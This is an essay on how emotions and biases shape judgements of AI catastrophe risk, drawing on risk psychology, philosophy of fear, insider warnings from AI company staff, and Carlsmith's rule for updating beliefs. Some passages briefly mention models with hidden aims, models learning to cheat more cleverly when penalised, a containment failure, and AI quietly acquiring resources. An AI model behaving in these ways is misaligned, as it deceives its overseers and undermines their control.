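People also respond poorly to small probabilities when they feel little emotion. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a study in which people would pay about the same average price to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these risks, and it is hard to decide what to pay without another risk for comparison. But in another study, people who saw several risks together would still pay only 20% more to remove 12 chances in 100,000 of a serious injury than to remove four.

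Sunstein and Zeckhauser tried to separate the effects of emotion and small probabilities by asking law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. At Harvard, students who read the plain description offered an average of $59 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and $241 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk. Those who read the gruesome description offered an average of $211 and $250. The description made a large difference to what students offered for the smaller risk and almost none for the larger one. But most of the groups had fewer than 20 students, so these averages could easily have come out differently.

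### Risks that do not register

Neglecting probability can also make people ignore a risk altogether. Sunstein describes insurance experiments in which people would pay little or nothing to cover risks below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss to cover risks above it. People seem to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", and a small change in probability can move a risk from one group to the other.

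In one study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. This is understandable for a single trip, but over 50,000 trips the chance of dying rises to about 1.2%. Governments have a similar reason to care about risks that individuals can reasonably ignore. A one in 500,000 chance of death is hardly worth one person's attention, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them can be expected to die.

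AI developers take small risks repeatedly too. If each new frontier model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, nobody would feel much fear about any particular release. After 100 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a person could be calm at every step and still accept a risk that would horrify them if they considered the total.

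Conversely, Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite evidence that people become more concerned after discussing an unlikely danger, even if most of what they hear is trustworthy assurance that the risk is tiny. They think the discussion helps people picture the danger. Someone who has spent a month reading rebuttals of AI doom may therefore end up more worried, without having learned anything that makes doom more probable.

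### Fear, anger and moods from elsewhere

Fear and anger can affect judgements of risk differently, although early theories grouped them together as unpleasant emotions. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Jennifer Lerner and colleagues report an experiment on a national sample of Americans soon after the attacks of September 2001. They prompted some people to think about what made them afraid about the attacks, and others about what made them angry. The frightened group then gave higher estimates of future risks and planned more precautions than the angry group. Lerner's explanation is that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger comes with a sense of knowing who is to blame and being able to do something about it.

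The main comparison was between fear and anger, so it shows that the two emotions lead to different judgements of risk, but not which one makes those judgements less accurate. Anger at whoever creates a risk can apparently raise concern as well. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a study that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. When the danger was statistically identical, people felt more threatened by the waste and were more inclined to act. This outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. The study compared outrage with relative indifference, so it does not contradict Lerner's result. A person who is furious with AI companies might worry more than someone who has never thought about them, but less than someone who is frightened.

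In both studies the emotion was about the danger itself. Psychologists call this *integral* emotion. *Incidental* emotion comes from something unrelated to the danger, as the fear and anger did in Lerner's experiments with Dacher Keltner, and any effect it has on an estimate of AI risk is an error.

The direction of that error is hard to predict. Efendic and colleagues found that people in a more pleasant mood treated risk and benefit more strongly as opposites, while earlier work had found this tendency to be stronger among people in a bad mood. Studies of how much risk people take, rather than how much they perceive, also conflict. Alempaki and colleagues reminded more than 1,900 participants of good or bad experiences and found no systematic effect on their willingness to take risks, although people took more risks the better they felt. *Chasing emotional losses* links negative feelings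 to taking more risks. Reducing a gloomy person's estimate of AI risk by a fixed percentage therefore won't reliably correct it.

### Feeling too little

Feelings are also a poor measure of quantity. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) argues that people are relatively insensitive to quantity when they value something by feeling rather than by calculation. In one experiment, people who saw a dot for each endangered panda would give more to save four than to save one. People who saw a picture of each panda would give about the same for either number, apparently because one appealing panda was enough to produce the feeling.

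*Scope insensitivity* is the tendency for feelings about a harm not to grow in proportion to its size. It distorts how bad an outcome seems, whereas probability neglect distorts how much its likelihood counts. Few people would feel anything like a thousand times worse about 8 billion deaths than about 8 million. Even very strong feelings about a danger as large as extinction will probably be weaker than its size warrants.

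For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most people thought extinction was the worst of the three and that humanity should try to prevent it. But most also judged the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead to be greater than the difference between 80% and 100% dead.

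This could be scope insensitivity, but people who count lives can reach the same answer. With 8 billion people alive, the first step adds 6.4 billion deaths and the second adds 1.6 billion. The second is worse only if one also counts what extinction would prevent, such as the lives of future generations. Philosophers disagree about how much those lives matter, so the majority's answer is not obviously a mistake.

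Some of the other results suggest that people had overlooked the future instead of deciding that it didn't matter. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences, when everyone was sterilised instead of killed, or when the species was zebras instead of humans. People seem to focus on the immediate deaths, and to think further ahead when there are fewer deaths or the victims are not human. Participants may also have taken the prompt to consider the long term as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, but that is a less likely explanation for the zebra result.

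### Do these errors make AI seem too dangerous or too safe?

Several of these errors could make the risk from AI seem larger than it is. Films have given people vivid pictures of machines turning on their makers. Companies are creating the danger for profit, which can provoke the kind of outrage people feel about nuclear waste. People who discuss AI catastrophe every day also have a lot of practice imagining it.

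Other errors could make the risk from AI seem smaller. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and many enjoy them, which probably makes AI seem safer. The scenarios that worry researchers often involve software quietly acquiring resources, which is hard to picture. If each new model poses only a small risk, people may never think the risk is large enough to care about. Even someone who estimates the probability correctly may fail to feel how much worse 8 billion deaths would be than a few thousand.

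These effects cannot simply be added up, because researchers have measured them in different units, such as dollars, points on a ten-point scale and shares of people choosing an option, and mostly for hazards other than AI. The effects also vary from person to person. An engineer who loves working on AI and an illustrator who has lost work to it may have opposite biases, and a survey of both could give a sensible average only because those biases cancel out.

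In the experiments on shocks, the researchers set the probability at 1% or 99%, so they could see how far people's responses departed from it. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. If a frightening film doubled someone's estimate and a helpful chatbot then halved it, an observer could not tell that person apart from someone whom neither had affected. A critic who shows that fear has raised some people's estimates has therefore not shown that the public's estimate is too high, nor can a campaigner conclude that it is too low just because people find extinction hard to imagine.

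Individuals can do somewhat better, because they can look for what in particular influences their own judgement. An engineer can ask whether AI would seem as safe if working on it were dull, and an illustrator can ask whether it would seem as dangerous if it had replaced only accountants. If the answer is no, the part of the estimate that depends on that feeling needs other support.

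## Can fear be justified, and is it evidence of danger?

People who ask whether a fear is "justified" may be asking whether the danger is real, whether the evidence supports the fear, or whether being afraid does some good. Someone whose fear of AI comes entirely from a film, for example, may lack good evidence but still face a real danger, and a careful engineer may feel calm about a system that is about to fail.

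### Fitting, reasonable and useful fear

An emotion is *fitting* when it represents its object correctly, as fear does when the danger is real. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned philosophers not to confuse whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is good to have. A cruel joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. In the philosopher Yao's summary, we should be suspicious of anyone who argues directly from the claim that a feeling is immoral to the claim that it is inaccurate.

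Fear can therefore be fitting but harmful. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, gives the example of a scuba diver whose panic makes it harder for her to reach the surface safely. If her air is running out, she is in danger, but she would do better to stay calm. Fear can also be unfitting but useful, as when a child keeps away from deep water because he believes that a troll lives in the village pond.

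The effects of fearing AI have no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but people use them to argue both that it is and that it isn't. One person argues that fear would let China overtake the United States, and concludes that there is little to be afraid of. Another argues that governments will act only if the public is frightened, and concludes that the danger must be great. Both may be right about the effects of fear, but their conclusions don't follow from those effects.

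Fear can also be reasonable without being fitting. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, uses the common term *warranted* for an emotion that a person's evidence justifies. Someone with good reason to believe they have won the lottery is warranted in feeling joy, even if they have won nothing. Nobody can yet check whether fear of an AI catastrophe is fitting, because that depends on systems that do not exist, but people can examine the evidence to check whether it is warranted. Even if AI turns out to be harmless, those who feared it in 2026 may have been reasonable.

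Blatter also describes an investor whose broker calls to say that the market has crashed, just before the investor's phone battery dies. The money is already either lost or safe, so in one sense there is no longer any chance of losing it, yet the investor's fear is reasonable. The same is true of someone who fears that a company has already trained a model with hidden aims. Whether the company has done so is already settled, but that is no reason for the person to calm down until they know the answer.

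### How much fear does a 5% chance merit?

Blatter takes danger to be a probability, above zero and below one, of harm to something valued. A 5% chance of catastrophe meets this definition, but so does a one in a trillion chance of being hit by a meteorite. So we need to know how much fear is fitting, as well as whether any is. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that an emotion can be the right kind for its object and still be too strong.

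The strength of fitting fear cannot simply be proportional to the expected number of deaths. A 5% chance that 8 billion people die means 400 million expected deaths, and nobody can feel 400 million times as afraid as they would for one person.

Comparing AI risk with a more familiar danger helps in judging how much fear it merits. Suppose a doctor tells someone that a lump has a 5% chance of being a cancer that will soon kill them. Most people would think it reasonable for that person to get the lump tested that week and sleep badly until the results came, but unreasonable to give away all their belongings. A 5% chance that AI will soon kill everyone includes the same chance of death for that person, and for their children and friends, so it seems to merit at least as much fear.

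The word "soon" matters, however. Carlsmith's original 5% covered nearly fifty years, or about 0.1% a year if the risk were spread evenly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is at least 1% a year, about ten times as much. A person who accepts Hubinger's estimate has reason to be considerably more afraid this year than one who accepts Carlsmith's.

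Neither estimate makes despair fitting. Blatter suggests that dread or despair fits a future harm better than fear does if the harm is certain, but allows that this is controversial. At a 5% chance, hope is as fitting as fear, and someone who despairs is treating a catastrophe as settled when they think it probably won't happen.

Fitting fear does not have to be constant. In 2003 researchers interviewed people in Trecastagni, a large village 18 kilometres from the summit of Mount Etna, three months after an eruption whose ash was visible from space. When asked for their main concerns about the place, residents mentioned the lack of social life more than twice as often as the volcano. Ware and Whittington (2020), in *'The harvest of despair'*, ask whether the villagers were neglecting a serious danger or were just calm enough to plan for the rest of their lives. The answer presumably depends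 on whether they had an evacuation plan. A good plan prompted by an hour of fear will still work after the fear has gone.

### What feelings can reveal about a risk

The philosopher Sabine Roeser, who works on the ethics of technology, argues that emotions help people notice moral features of a risk that calculations of probability and harm leave out. Two risks can be equally likely to kill the same number of people but differ in whether those people agreed to the risk and whether they benefit from it. A climber who accepts a 1% chance of death to reach a summit wrongs nobody, but a company that imposes the same risk on a village for profit wrongs the villagers. Someone who feels indignant on the villagers' behalf has noticed that they were put in danger without their consent and for someone else's benefit, which the percentage leaves out.

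The same complaint applies to AI companies. Their investors would collect much of the profit from advanced AI, while everybody would share the risk of extinction, and the companies have asked almost nobody's permission. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Such a gamble can be wrong even if it will probably succeed.

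Roeser's view suggests another way to interpret the study in which people reacted more strongly to nuclear waste than to equally dangerous radon. They were mistaken if they thought the waste was more likely to kill them, but they may have been right to want more done about it if their reason was that somebody had imposed it on them.

However, an unfair risk is no more likely to lead to disaster than a fair one. Lack of consent also counts against some precautions, since a patient who dies waiting for a delayed cure may never have agreed to the delay. Feelings are unreliable even about morality. For centuries, people were indignant about interfaith marriages, which wronged nobody.

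This unreliability is one reason to look for evidence beyond the feeling. Some philosophers think an emotion justifies a judgement of value much as seeing a green door justifies believing that it is green. Michael Brady argues against this comparison in *Emotional Insight* (2013). According to Ware and Whittington, he holds that emotions, unlike perceptions, capture people's attention in a way that can prompt a search for reasons. Somebody who sees a green door does not usually look for further evidence of its colour, but somebody who feels uneasy about a stranger wants to know what is wrong with him, which the unease itself does little to explain.

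On Brady's account, indignation at AI companies should lead people to ask whom the companies consulted and who will bear the consequences if things go wrong. If the answers support the indignation, they are the reason to blame the companies, and someone who feels no indignation can blame them for the same reason. Similarly, fear of AI is a reason to find out whether AI is dangerous, but it doesn't settle the matter.

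This works only if the search is fair. Ware and Whittington cite experiments in which frightened people were worse at spotting targets near the edge of a screen, and add that fear tends to make information about high risks seem more reliable than information about low ones. People who start looking because they are afraid may therefore find mostly reasons to be afraid, so it would help to have someone less frightened look too. However, a calm person may never start looking.

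### Hans Jonas and the duty to be afraid

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear a larger role. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), which influenced the German Green Party, he argued that modern technology had given people power over generations they would never meet. He thought people naturally feared for themselves and their families but not for strangers in the distant future, so they had a duty to imagine the harm to those strangers vividly enough to become afraid. He called this the "heuristics of fear". Ferguson links the phrase to the Greek word for discovery, since Jonas thought people could learn from their fears what they "really cherish".

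Jonas claimed that imagining a loss shows people what they value. He also claimed that gloomy forecasts should take priority over hopeful ones when the stakes are high enough. A person could accept either claim and reject the other.

Anyone can try out the claim about values by imagining that AI systems run every government and company well. Everyone is healthy and rich, but no human can ever again change anything important. Someone who finds this horrifying has learned that they value having a say, not only staying alive and comfortable. Someone who finds it pleasant may have learned that they fear losing control to AI mainly because it could lead to death. These two people should disagree about how bad some AI outcomes would be, even if they agree on every probability.

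The exercise can still miss things that people care about. Participants in Schubert and colleagues' study of extinction often seemed to overlook future generations until the researchers told them to consider the long term. The exercise can also exaggerate how much people care about something. Someone terrified of losing status to a machine may decide on reflection that status never mattered much. Jonas acknowledged that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves fear, and he called fear a useful "first word", but not the last, in the search for what is good.

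Ferguson also objects that people can recognise duties to future generations by reasoning, without being afraid, and that Jonas did not say who should be afraid or how much. It is hard to believe, for example, that a young child has a duty to imagine the end of the world.

Even when the exercise works, it provides no evidence about how likely the loss is. A person who spends an evening vividly imagining extinction will probably end up frightened whether or not extinction is likely. Since the fear is equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the person's credence should not change.

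Jonas argued that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, and that people lose much of their freedom to change course once a technology is under way. These are serious reasons for caution, but high stakes do not make the gloomier forecast more likely.

Even as a rule for action, giving priority to pessimistic forecasts can let the least careful forecaster decide what to do. Suppose two careful forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 10%. The rule then means acting as though the risk were 10%. If a third person thinks about it for an afternoon and announces 60%, the rule means acting on 60%. Judging how well supported each forecast is would prevent this, but then the quality of a forecast matters more than how pessimistic it is. There are also pessimistic forecasts about halting AI, such as a plague that AI could have stopped, so Sunstein's objection to the precautionary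 principle also applies to the rule.

A weaker version of Jonas's claim is more defensible. If two forecasts are about equally well supported, it makes sense to prepare for the worse one when the burden of preparing is small compared with the possible loss.

### When to trust a hunch

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied firefighters, describes a commander who ordered his crew out of a burning house without knowing why. Moments later, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, and the commander had noticed that the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. His crew were right to obey before anyone could give a reason. This suggests an exception to Brady's account, since an unexplained feeling can be evidence if feelings of that kind have usually been right.

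Klein tended to admire expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its failures. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling confident is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

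A hunch that AI will cause a catastrophe meets neither condition, because nobody has seen repeated attempts to build superintelligence and learned which signs precede failure. A hunch that all will be well is no better, though it can feel more like experience. An executive who has seen thirty years of alarms about technology come to nothing may have learned a real pattern, but those technologies were all less intelligent than the people using them, so the pattern may not apply to advanced AI.

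Hunches about smaller matters can be much more reliable. An engineer who reads what models write all day, and usually finds out within hours whether a model has cheated, may learn to sense cheating before she can point to it. If she feels uneasy about a new model, her colleagues should look at it. But she has had no such feedback on her feelings about human extinction. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not others, and may not realise where their skill ends.

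Near misses could supply some of the missing feedback. Ware and Whittington point out that we would call a stretch of road dangerous if it had many near misses, even if it had few accidents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a containment failure that gave companies quick and fairly clear feedback about their safeguards. But it was not a near miss for extinction, because the models involved were far too weak to cause it. People who had expected containment to fail earned some trust in their judgement about containment, but much less in their judgement about extinction.

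### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Few outsiders can examine an AI company's unreleased models. Official testers sometimes can, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But for most people, an insider's alarm is one of the few signs of what such models can do. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he announced his resignation on 8 September, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees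 were generally more worried.

None of them said existing models could do this. Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Some of their claims deserve more trust than others. Hubinger is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and Marks is very well placed to judge present methods, which he said could only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*). Coxon's work in pretraining gave him regular feedback on how fast models were improving, so he was a good judge of whether progress was slowing. But Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and Coxon's talk of the end of the decade concern an event nobody has practice in predicting, so the lack of a plan is better evidence for an outsider than the percentage.

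VandeHei and Allen call the warnings vague and impossible to validate, but argue that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models. A likelihood ratio shows how both could be true. Suppose a reader puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%. The reader thinks there is a 60% chance that senior researchers would issue such warnings if a catastrophe were coming, and a 30% chance that they would do so if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 2. Odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19, and the probability rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%. (That this is close to Hubinger's own figure is a coincidence.)

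The same evidence would move someone who starts at 0.1% to 0.2%, and someone who starts at 25% to 40%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the warnings are as evidence and still hold very different probabilities afterwards.

#### Selection

The ratio of 2 depends heavily on the 30%. If worried people are especially likely to join Anthropic, we should expect to hear warnings from its staff even if AI is safe. People who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, and Coxon joined partly because of its reputation for caution, according to Asianet Newsable. Raising the 30% to 50% reduces the likelihood ratio to 1.2, which raises the reader's estimate from 5% to only 5.9%.

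Senior staff may be more worried because they know more than their juniors, but selection could also explain the difference if the company's earliest recruits were the most worried people. It would help to know whether their fears grew after they joined, since selection wouldn't explain that. VandeHei and Allen say that the dozens of insiders they talked to over several months sounded increasingly concerned. This is better evidence than a single high estimate, although colleagues can frighten one another.

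News coverage adds its own selection effect. Newspapers around the world reported that Coxon had resigned in alarm, but an employee who studied the same models and felt reassured would probably not have told a reporter.

#### Shared sources

Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 8 and raise a probability of 5% to about 30%. But the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were not independent. Coxon was partly reporting what his colleagues had told him, and he said phrases such as "endgame" and "crunch time" were direct quotations from them. Hubinger was answering Coxon's post. If all three were passing on much the same office conversations, their combined ratio may be little more than 2.

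Some of what alarmed them was already public. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that recent hacking incidents at several companies showed the danger. A reader who has already raised their estimate of the danger because of those incidents would be counting the same evidence twice if they raised it again because the incidents worried Coxon.

Warnings can also seem more numerous as people repeat them. The Tribune's *TechTonic* attributes one estimate above 10% to Anthropic's head of alignment and another to "another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger", apparently counting the same man twice. Common Dreams lists Jonathan Richard Schwarz, formerly of Google DeepMind, among researchers speaking out after Coxon's resignation, but he described a worry about AI companies gaining too much power, so it would be a mistake to count him as another witness to the risk of extinction.

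#### What the speaker gives up

VandeHei and Allen report that critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit the largest firms. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public, perhaps at a valuation of $2 trillion. Admitting that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would probably not attract investors, though it might still attract regulation.

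Coxon had less to gain. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He also claimed that senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press, the opposite of what one would expect from a marketing campaign. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a Stanford professor asked him in November why he did not give them up, Coxon agreed they were "blood money" but said he liked money.

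Giving something up is good evidence of sincerity, which makes the charge of hype much less plausible in Coxon's case, but it is weak evidence that he is right. People have sold their houses because they sincerely believed the world would end on a particular day. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He feared that the pressure to race would make companies do so later.

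Calm insiders should face the same questions. The Tribune quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, as saying there is a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending by 2030. Huang gives up nothing by saying so, and he has had no more feedback about extinction than Hubinger has. No evidence could justify a probability of exactly zero. Still, the two men may disagree less than it seems, because Hubinger's decade runs until 2036 and he could think nearly all of the risk comes after 2030.

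By November, Coxon was no longer sure he had been right to leave, and he said he might go back to an AI company. He wondered whether he could do more good by staying and working on safety. He did not say he now thought AI was less dangerous, so people who raised their estimate of the danger when he resigned have no reason to lower it because of his doubts.

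## What if feelings and estimates of AI risk disagree?

Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and feel almost nothing about it. Joe Carlsmith describes being in this position for years in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He could picture burned cities when he thought about nuclear war and body bags when he thought about engineered diseases, but for AI he could picture little except perhaps tiny robots. He once asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing them, and the colleague suggested "whirling knives". Carlsmith found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but at a gut level he still expected life to go on as normal.

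At first he thought this might be a sign that the arguments were wrong. He later gave less weight to his calm, because gut feelings are a poor guide to a future unlike the present. Soldiers who accept that some of their friends will die can still be shocked when it happens. Everyone knows they will die, but some people only take it in when a doctor shows them a scan, and their earlier calm was not evidence that they wouldn't die.

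He also noticed that his gut reactions didn't always reflect what he already knew. He had expected language models to improve fast, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the newest ones. In April 2023 he read about 25 AI agents in a simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe he was living in a simulation himself, even though a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see such an experiment.

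### What the rule requires

Carlsmith criticizes himself using the same kind of weighted average that Ord and colleagues used for arguments that may be flawed. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that their credence will later be 40% must have a credence of at least 0.25 × 0.40 = 10% now, even if it would fall to zero in every other case. For the same reason, nobody should think their credence is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to rise tenfold.

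These limits are strict for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Someone who accepts that figure should think their estimate has at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If an impressive new model would raise it to 1%, they must think such a model almost impossible. Similarly, suppose a sceptic's estimate is below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument for catastrophe, but would rise to 1% if one did. The sceptic must then think publication less than 10% likely. The same limits apply to pessimists, so someone 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of their estimate ever falling to 99%.

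Carlsmith explains that people can follow the rule and still predict which way their credence will probably move, though the rule is sometimes taken to forbid this. A voter who is 99% sure that a candidate has won, and is about to check the newspaper, will almost certainly become surer. The small chance of a fall from 99% to zero balances the large chance of a rise to 100%.

Carlsmith's main example of a mistake involves GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If they would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model and at 10% otherwise, their credence now should be

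0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

or 42%. But a model they have never seen may not frighten them much, so they might guess that it would raise the risk only to 20%. They then arrive at 18%. When the model comes out as expected, they look at it and jump to 50%.

In principle, someone could make money from a person with this inconsistency. The person might agree in advance that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. They expect the ticket to be worth $20, but when the time comes they think it is worth $50. People can refuse such bets, as one reader objected, but they still have to choose a career or a policy, and someone who believes the risk is 18% may choose differently from someone who believes it is 42%.

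Carlsmith found the same problem in his own 2021 estimate. His overall figure of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if relevantly advanced AI arrived. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought such a change less than 50% likely. He thought he might just have been wrong and should say "oops", rather than insisting that new evidence must have justified the change.

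This limit on the rule is sensible, because someone who now thinks 20% is right should not give a lower number just to make last year's 0.1% look reasonable.

### When more worry is no mistake

A person can expect to become more worried without having made a mistake. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance of advanced AI by some date and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it arrives, with no risk otherwise. They should now put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5%. That estimate will rise to 10% if advanced AI arrives and fall to zero if it does not, so it has an even chance of doubling.

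Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a similar example about a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the estimated risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passenger therefore thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising the estimate to 10%, while still expecting to survive.

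The worry should later fall if the waterfall turns out to be small. In the AI example, 95 of every 100 possible futures would have no catastrophe, and in 50 of those advanced AI would never arrive. In the other 45 it would arrive and prove safe, so the person's credence would rise to 10% and then drop to zero.

The rise has to stop at 10% unless the person also learns something about how dangerous the AI is. Someone who jumps to 50% merely because AI has arrived on schedule either underestimated the risk before or is overestimating it now. The example also assumes that nobody can tell safe systems from dangerous ones in advance. If reliable tests could do that years earlier, most people who expected AI to be safe should expect to become less worried before it arrived.

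### Credences and moods

The rule does not apply to moods, so today's fear need not equal the average of tomorrow's possible fears. A patient may be calm for weeks before an operation and terrified on the morning itself, while knowing throughout that the risk of death is 1%. This is consistent, because fear also depends on how close a danger is and how vividly someone imagines it.

Someone who expects to feel frightened when a new model comes out therefore has no reason to raise their estimate now. If they expect to *believe* catastrophe is more likely, they may have a reason, but only if they also expect to be judging well at the time. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a flying phobia who knows that, once on the plane, they will think a crash is much more likely. They should not adopt that estimate in advance.

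Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more of AI. He applies this in both directions, so if he later sees an advanced system and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should count that as evidence too. But seeing something up close can also make people too calm. When an AI passes a coding interview and their daily life hasn't changed, they may conclude that it can't be the scary thing they had in mind.

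His trust in his future self seems justified when that self will have test results that nobody has yet. It is harder to justify when the only difference will be that the machine is in front of him. Someone can tell these cases apart by writing down, before a release, what the model will probably be able to do and what credence each result would justify. If the results match the forecast but their credence still changes, they can check the note and ask whether they missed something then or are overreacting now.

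Feeling frightened one evening is not enough to show that someone's estimate of AI risk has changed. Carlsmith's worry varies from day to day, and Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, someone who has to give a probability would do better to review all the evidence than to report how they feel that day.

### Did people change their minds too late?

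In November 2026, after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, many people began to expect powerful AI sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought their expectations had shifted in the right direction but should have done so months earlier. He asked what they had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same about their own progress. He also points out that the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, included an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up.

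People who had expected METR to confirm a doubling broke Carlsmith's rule if they waited for the report before changing their minds. But the speed-up surprised others, including the AI Futures Project, whose August model had implied it was very unlikely. The rule allows a large change after such a surprise. The stronger form of thezvi's complaint is that forecasters should have expected the speed-up, given what the companies had already published.

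The defence is that independent evidence deserved much more weight than the companies' word. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that most details about the technology had come from the companies. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. METR saw benchmark results for models that outsiders could not test. Even thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

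An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 20% that Anthropic's progress has doubled. They think the company would say so with 80% probability if it were true and 50% if it were not, so hearing the company's claim raises their credence to about 29%. They also think METR would confirm the doubling with 70% probability if it were true and 10% if it were not, which gives about a 27% chance of confirmation. If METR does confirm it in November, their credence should rise to about 74%, even though they had already taken the company's claim seriously.

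Outsiders who believed everything Anthropic published might also have underestimated the speed-up. METR compared the company's public August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL. This weakens thezvi's suggestion that people only had to believe what the companies said, although the later estimate for Opus 5.5 should have narrowed the gap.

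His complaint is fairer when applied to the AI Futures Project. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's evidence went against this change in particular. The forecasters may have had good reasons for it at the time, but their earlier view now looks better.

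People can change their minds too late and then go too far. In *AI #194*, thezvi says there has been "too much updating", only part of which is catching up. For example, someone who should have been at 35% might have stayed at 15% until October, then jumped to 60% in November. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, while the AI Futures Project calls it likely. Ramez Naam's data on slower progress in real research are one reason to prefer the lower estimate.

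The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar alarm that month, in a podcast that thezvi (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano said that what had been a hypothetical future risk was now a severe risk within the next six to twelve months. Thezvi thinks Christiano might have described much the same scenario ten years ago, apart from the timing. If so, some of Christiano's alarm is like that of the passenger who has seen no sign but is now close to the waterfall. But he also has newer evidence about the danger itself. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) point to models that sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

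### Should people try to feel what they believe?

If someone's feelings about a risk are weaker than their beliefs about it, one remedy is to imagine the danger until it feels real. This could help someone who agrees that the risk is serious but never acts on it. If they still can't take the scenario seriously after imagining it vividly, they may not really believe the risk is serious.

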